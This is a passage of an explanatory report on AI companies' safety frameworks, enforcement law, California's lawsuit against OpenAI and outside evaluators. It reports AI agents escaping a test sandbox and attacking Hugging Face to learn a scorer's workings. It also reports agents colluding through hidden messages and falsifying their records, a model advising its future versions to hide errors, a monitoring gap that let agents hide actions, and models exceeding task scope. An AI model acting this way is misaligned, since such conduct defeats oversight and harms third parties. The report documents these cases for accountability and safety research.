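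A scorecard may also influence companies indirectly, through campaigners who use its results. Wang and colleagues describe Kogen's study of an older index that rates technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information, which could make breaking a promise more damaging to a company even if it didn't care about its score.

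The safety index shows less sign of any effect. Seven of the eight companies graded in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and the July 2026 edition scored lower in the later one. Some of the changes are trivial. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its grade in the summary table from a C+ to a C. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but xAI had stopped answering the survey, and the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

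Only Meta's score improved, from 1.10 to 1.32, and the Future of Life Institute praised the company for publishing a more detailed safety framework. The institute also notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those laws are at least as likely to have caused Meta's change as any wish for a better grade.

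An index could separate the effect of scoring from the effect of law by keeping its indicators fixed for several editions and telling companies about only a randomly chosen half of them. Companies should improve faster on the disclosed half if scoring changes their behaviour. If they improved only on that half, they would probably be working on their scores more than on safety.

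## What AI companies did when their own safety rules applied

Applying a safety framework to a finished model can mean extra computing, slower research or a cancelled release. Only a few decisions about applying one have become public.

### Rules that companies followed

The first version of Anthropic's framework, published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic first applied these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but Anthropic said it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added real-time filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it tightened security around the model's weights.

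In a research paper that January, Anthropic's staff had reported that an earlier version of the filters added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. Anthropic could have waited for firmer evidence before accepting such an increase. No American law required the safeguards, and no public disaster had forced the company to adopt them, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence that a framework can change what a company does. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic sells its models partly on a reputation for caution and might have added similar filters anyway.

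Anthropic had also made the rule easier to meet eight days earlier. Version 2.2 of the framework no longer required the company to guard against theft by sophisticated insiders at this level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, objected that Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to comply.

OpenAI made a more drastic promise in its April 2025 framework. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level when it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

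On 7 August the company said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. When it began releasing Astra on 3 September, it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refused advanced hacking requests.

This is close to what the framework required. But OpenAI restarted the training run four days before it formally placed Astra at the Critical level, and the public has little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statement that the safeguards were adequate by then. The restrictions also cost the company much less than cancelling the release would have, since ordinary subscribers could still use Astra for other work.

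### Rules met late or in part

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on keeping future, much more capable AI under control, and promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to the promised share.

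OpenAI said it was moving the team's work into its other research groups. It had never published how many processors the 20 per cent represented or how much it would provide each year, so outsiders could not calculate the shortfall. In theory, the company could still provide the whole amount before the four years end in July 2027. A yearly figure would have helped outsiders check the promise and made it harder for OpenAI to postpone.

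Google's delay was shorter and better documented. It had promised in the White House commitments to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report of this kind, until mid-April. A fuller technical report followed later that month. Google said the March release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available.

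In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. Nobody has shown that Google skipped a test. The delay still mattered because people used the model for three weeks with no published account of its risks. If a company can postpone its report by calling a model "experimental", it can decide when the reporting deadline starts.

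xAI was late with its whole framework. It published a draft in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but the draft covered only future models, and the company said it would finish a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and xAI published the framework on 20 August. Writing such a document costs almost nothing compared with delaying a model, so the theory would predict that xAI kept this promise. But anyone could see the missed deadline and nobody penalised the company for it. In terms of the condition, p was close to one and q close to zero.

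OpenAI and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, disagreed about what OpenAI's safety framework meant when it was applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

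OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal safety advisers had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

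To OpenAI's credit, it stated its interpretation in the safety report released with the model, so critics could challenge it at once. But OpenAI was interpreting a rule that applied to itself, and it clarified the rule in the same week that the rule would have burdened it. An outside body with authority to settle the rule's meaning beforehand would have prevented much of the argument.

### Rules rewritten before they bound

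In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its rules ("we may adjust our requirements") if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

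The argument for OpenAI's clause is that when a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one company's restraint protects few people and loses it customers. Under the clause, as in the model by Han and colleagues, a company's restraint depends on how its rivals behave, but unlike the model, the clause has no penalty for cheating. It also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Each developer could lower its safeguards a little after another did, and still truthfully claim to be more careful than at least one competitor.

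When Anthropic announced its safety framework in 2023, it said the rules would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks its models posed.

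Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that no one would benefit if the company stopped training while competitors raced ahead. The models of competition give this argument some support, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment setting off an alarm.

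Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise would only matter when a pause would hurt the company. No public evidence shows that Anthropic was about to have to pause in February 2026, so the revision did not excuse a known breach. But it removed the part of the framework that would have best tested whether the framework made Anthropic do anything it would not have done anyway.

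Some revisions make a framework stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its rules after an attack by its own AI agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which is substantial for a developer short of processors. Companies learn from mistakes, and a framework that nobody could change would soon be out of date. A fairer rule would let stricter provisions apply immediately but delay weaker ones until the company had published its reasons and outsiders had had time to respond.

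### Frameworks, incidents and public pressure in summer 2026

In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and commissioned an outside investigation. It also promised stronger controls on agents and better-isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

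The High level in OpenAI's framework, which the company had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly governs release. These models were still in testing, where the company deliberately leaves out some protections to learn what a model can do. OpenAI could therefore have followed its release rules perfectly and still had this accident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives more attention to earlier stages, with sandboxes (sealed test environments) during research and close monitoring when staff use a model internally.

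More incidents followed. According to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months after they occurred, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it said it would lean towards openness even when it was unsure how important an incident was.

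OpenAI slowed its work three times between August and October, apparently for different reasons. The framework best explains the August restrictions on Astra, because the model was approaching a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt. But OpenAI also paused some training that month to improve its safeguards after the July attack. The attack also suggested how capable its models had become, so its influence is hard to separate from the framework's.

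In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It set teams of agents to attack its own defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the company disclosed it. Public reaction to this incident therefore can't have prompted the decision, but two months of scrutiny over the July attack may have made OpenAI quicker to stop.

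OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

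The third decision was probably the most expensive. In late September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks in internal tests. The framework, read strictly, might have forbidden the release, since a model with such strong hacking abilities needs safeguards against acting on its own initiative. But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public breakout would have badly damaged a company that was under investigation and preparing to go public.

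A framework's separate effect would be clear only if it required an expensive pause when nothing had gone wrong and few people were watching. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 come closest, though they raised costs and did not stop a release. The events of 2026 show that a large developer will interrupt its most valuable work after a frightening failure, but they are much weaker evidence that a written rule alone would make it do so.

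### How a promise becomes enforceable

The FTC has long treated a company's claim about its safeguards as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This standard is easier to enforce against statements of present fact than against promises. If a company says "we monitor every test", one unmonitored test is evidence that the statement was false, but if it says "we will monitor every test" and later decides not to, the agency may have to show that the company never meant to keep its promise.

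In October 2026, Curi reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also intended to question senior executives under oath. A subpoena compels a company to provide information and is not a finding that it broke the law. If the FTC wins a case over a first deceptive claim, it usually cannot fine the company, but it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it.

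Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses third parties to check both, and makes sure that staff carry out the policies. Developers must review it every year. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a case like GPT-5.3-Codex could lead to a fine. The attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into that release.

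The law requires a company to follow its current rules but lets it write weaker ones. A developer that makes an important change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause pledge under this law without penalty. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the requirement a low floor because a company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

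New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write, publish and follow safety rules, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law on outside audits, which California's law does not require. In Gujarat, audits became honest only after researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, so the effect of any audit law will depend heavily on the auditors' independence.

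| Law | What a company can violate | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The ban on deceptive or unfair practices | Usually none for a first violation; fines for breaking a later order |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Its own published framework, or the duty to be truthful about it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its own published safety rules, or the duty to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
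| California's Unfair Competition Law | The ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | $2,500 per violation in most cases |

Companies have tried to use voluntary promises to limit such laws. In August, while California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That might have spared companies some duplicated paperwork, but it would also have let them follow a promise with weaker penalties, or none, instead of a state law.

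A government can also turn a promise into a contract. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarises a Politico report on the agreement. The binding commitments were in force when the agents escaped in July and did not prevent the failure, though this does not establish whether OpenAI breached them.

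### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On 16 November 2026 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. This was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, though several states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including eight on a single day in October.

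The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not Senate Bill 53. One reason may be that Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an attack on one company's servers may not qualify. The Unfair Competition Law has no such minimum.

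California makes several separate allegations:

- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In fact, it tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without proper oversight.
- It failed to follow its own internal policies and carried on testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.
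- It withheld details of other incidents, and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

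OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said in a statement to the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company also denies stonewalling. It says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the July attack, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

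If other companies have the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no less careful than the industry norm. This is a weaker answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. California also cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was foreseeable. Company lawyers may conclude that publishing fewer warnings is safer, although Senate Bill 53 limits how much a large developer can leave out.

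The state wants a court to order safer testing, make the defendants give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of them up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each misleading statement, or each person who received one. Even so, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the fines.

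As of late November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. If the case settles before trial, much of that record may never become public.

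## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

California needs subpoenas and a court to obtain OpenAI's internal records. Outside evaluators see such records by agreement with a developer, which decides how much to show them and often has a say in what they publish. For years, most evaluators saw little beyond the models they tested shortly before release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies.

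### What evaluators can check at each level of access

An evaluator with access only to a finished model can measure many dangerous abilities by giving it tasks and seeing what it does. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work independently for long periods.

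These tests are less informative about models that can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, therefore wants evaluators to have *white-box access*, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal calculations as well as read its answers.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. A model might start hiding its mistakes halfway through training because the automatic scorer rewards work that looks finished. By the end, it may hide them so well that a tester finds nothing. An evaluator with the checkpoints could see the change happen, and one who also had the training data and rewards could work out which tasks had encouraged it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported a similar case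 in which GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Internal records show how a company uses its models before release and whether its monitoring works. Tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during this period, such as the attack on Hugging Face. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, outside audits usually took place after training and shortly before release. These audits left little time to find misbehaviour and did not cover internal use.

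METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to fill this gap by assessing companies periodically rather than assessing each new model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR also saw non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It assessed whether agents inside a company had the means, motive and opportunity to keep themselves running without the staff's knowledge or permission. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report, but METR says they had no editorial control over the report.

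Employees can tell an evaluator things that nobody wrote down, such as which tests they distrust. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An evaluator who can ask an engineer what is missing is harder to mislead with selected documents.

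### What outside reviews found and what companies changed

Outside evaluators can find serious flaws even with limited access. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities. The testers first thought an attacker could not use them, but after more work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says its work with government testers has produced "real-world security improvements". It had a commercial reason to make them, since a flaw that lets strangers take over customers' sessions would badly hurt its business.

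METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to peer review. Anthropic argues that a particular risk from its models is low, and METR examines the argument and the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. But they had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a company determined to mislead them could probably have done so.

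A later review gives some evidence that companies respond. METR (2026) assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers the dangers of AI automating research. METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It published both reviews in May, with an appendix listing the differences, so readers can trace how the assessment changed, which is rare in auditing. However, a more accurate report about a model doesn't mean that the company handled the model more safely.

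Two other exercises tested safeguards directly. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, in the pilot review that found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, using OpenAI computers that never left the premises.

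At both companies, one or two outsiders found flaws within three weeks, which suggests that the companies' own checks had missed a good deal. The public cannot judge how serious the flaws at OpenAI were or how well its repairs worked, since the repairs have not been verified. OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. OpenAI has since agreed in principle to another assessment of its monitoring.

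These reviews raised the chance of finding a problem, and the companies apparently fixed problems that were cheap to fix. A finding that called for delaying a profitable model would be a much harder test of their commitments.

### Six days investigating the Hugging Face attack

The July attack led to a different kind of outside work, an accident investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, under contract to METR, went to OpenAI at the end of July for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

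The extra visits made a large difference. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) began with about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 and covering the vast majority of the agents involved. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' plan, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work, so they would have got part of the story wrong if they had published after two days.

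They found that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not at stealing the answers, so guarding the answers more closely probably would not have stopped it.

Nobody could read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models whose agents had used the message board. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. For example, an automated search for transcripts in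 which agents had falsified their own entries found 96, about 7 per cent, but missed several others, including that of the agent that had started the message board. The true number is therefore probably higher.

The investigation also left out much that the public might want to know. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested, on whether the test's design contributed to the misbehaviour. They excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't query it. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, the proposal included tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, and METR expected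 a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in public. The investigators said they had noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

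Dependence on companies for access can influence even an unpaid evaluator. In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for admitting the pressure. Theory predicts the same pressure on any evaluator who needs permission to return.

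OpenAI drew partly on the investigation for its own report. The investigators did not examine the stronger controls that OpenAI promised, so their work can't show whether the investigation influenced those controls or whether the controls were good enough.

### The dispute over publication

Publication became the main difficulty as Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated longer visits by outside reviewers. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

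Companies' worry about leaks is reasonable. To find out whether training taught a model to deceive, an evaluator may need to see the data, rewards and methods that a rival would like to copy. The same evaluators also work with several competitors. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. A researcher could let something slip or later take a job at a rival. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Companies that expect leaks will show evaluators less, which will limit what the evaluators can find.

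But this argument justifies removing particular details from a report much better than it justifies a veto over the conclusions. An evaluator can usually write that a training run rewarded deception without printing the reward formula. Some cases will still be hard because information that a company considers crucial property can also be relevant to a model's risks, as one person with experience of such reviews told Reuters. Readers then have to trust somebody's judgement about what to remove, and it helps if the evaluator can at least tell them that something is missing.

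On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. It gave up any right to veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It kept a right to make narrow redactions, but agreed that METR could question them in public without revealing what they covered. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The press reports may have helped, but the talks might have ended the same way without them.

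### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms compared

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
3. Those in the third have access much like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

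METR is so far the only evaluator in the third tier. Its six researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will afterwards consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

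OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. It will check four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will study whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

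| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | An on-site team for six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and periods, with checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
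| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Control over publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
| Right to disclose limits | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

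METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that METR will set its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the announcement that the work is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

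Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a different role. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it makes their relationship unusual for an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

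Payment seems to be less of a problem for these evaluators than for ordinary auditors. METR accepts no payment from any company for risk assessments. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Both evaluators therefore avoid the fees that gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to lie. However, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and no evaluator has a legal right to return. OpenAI can also reject individual members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

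Two of the restrictions at OpenAI could matter a lot. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it gives OpenAI influence over whether Apollo can publish facts that only OpenAI's employees know.

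The other restriction prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another internal model, it would send its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see that finding. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

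METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than either of these, but six people can cover only part of a large company. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He considers the arrangement a pilot and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable. A small team can still deter misconduct if staff cannot predict what it will examine, which is a good reason to let METR choose what to investigate.

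Krell also objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with the examiners that regulators place permanently in large banks, because those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports the same comparison. The comparison also fails because bank examiners have a regulator's authority and stay whether or not the bank likes their findings, while no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

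METR has since published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one covering misalignment (20 October) and the other automated research (5 November). Anthropic issued that report before announcing METR's new access, so the reviews are a poor test of what evaluators add by working inside the company. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will not end before January 2027.

### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

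On 12 September, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also embed evaluators and give them "employee-like access". The November agreements do not provide this access, and Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics pointed to several differences. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably make anyone worried about a manager's decision hesitate to talk. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise"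 that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company could set different terms for each assessor and had the final say over much of what they would investigate.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose for their importance to key safety claims.

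The missing standards may explain any caution in the first agreements, but the access is still not employee-like. OpenAI had not kept its pledge by the end of November, though it may still do so. It describes the agreements as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. The pledge's wording makes progress hard to measure, because employees at OpenAI have very different levels of access. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams is more precise, because METR can ask what those teams see.

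Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers the evaluators credible and their work valuable, but he too thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord is much easier to satisfy because it requires an independent assessment of safety controls but no particular level of access.

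### Standards, licences and independent funding

The Accord's audit clause is worded so loosely that a company could report compliance after hiring a firm that mainly helps its engineers and showing the findings only to a committee of its board. OpenAI presented all four agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring fits the clause well because it tests a safety control, but Goodfire's debugging, though it may be useful, fits less well.

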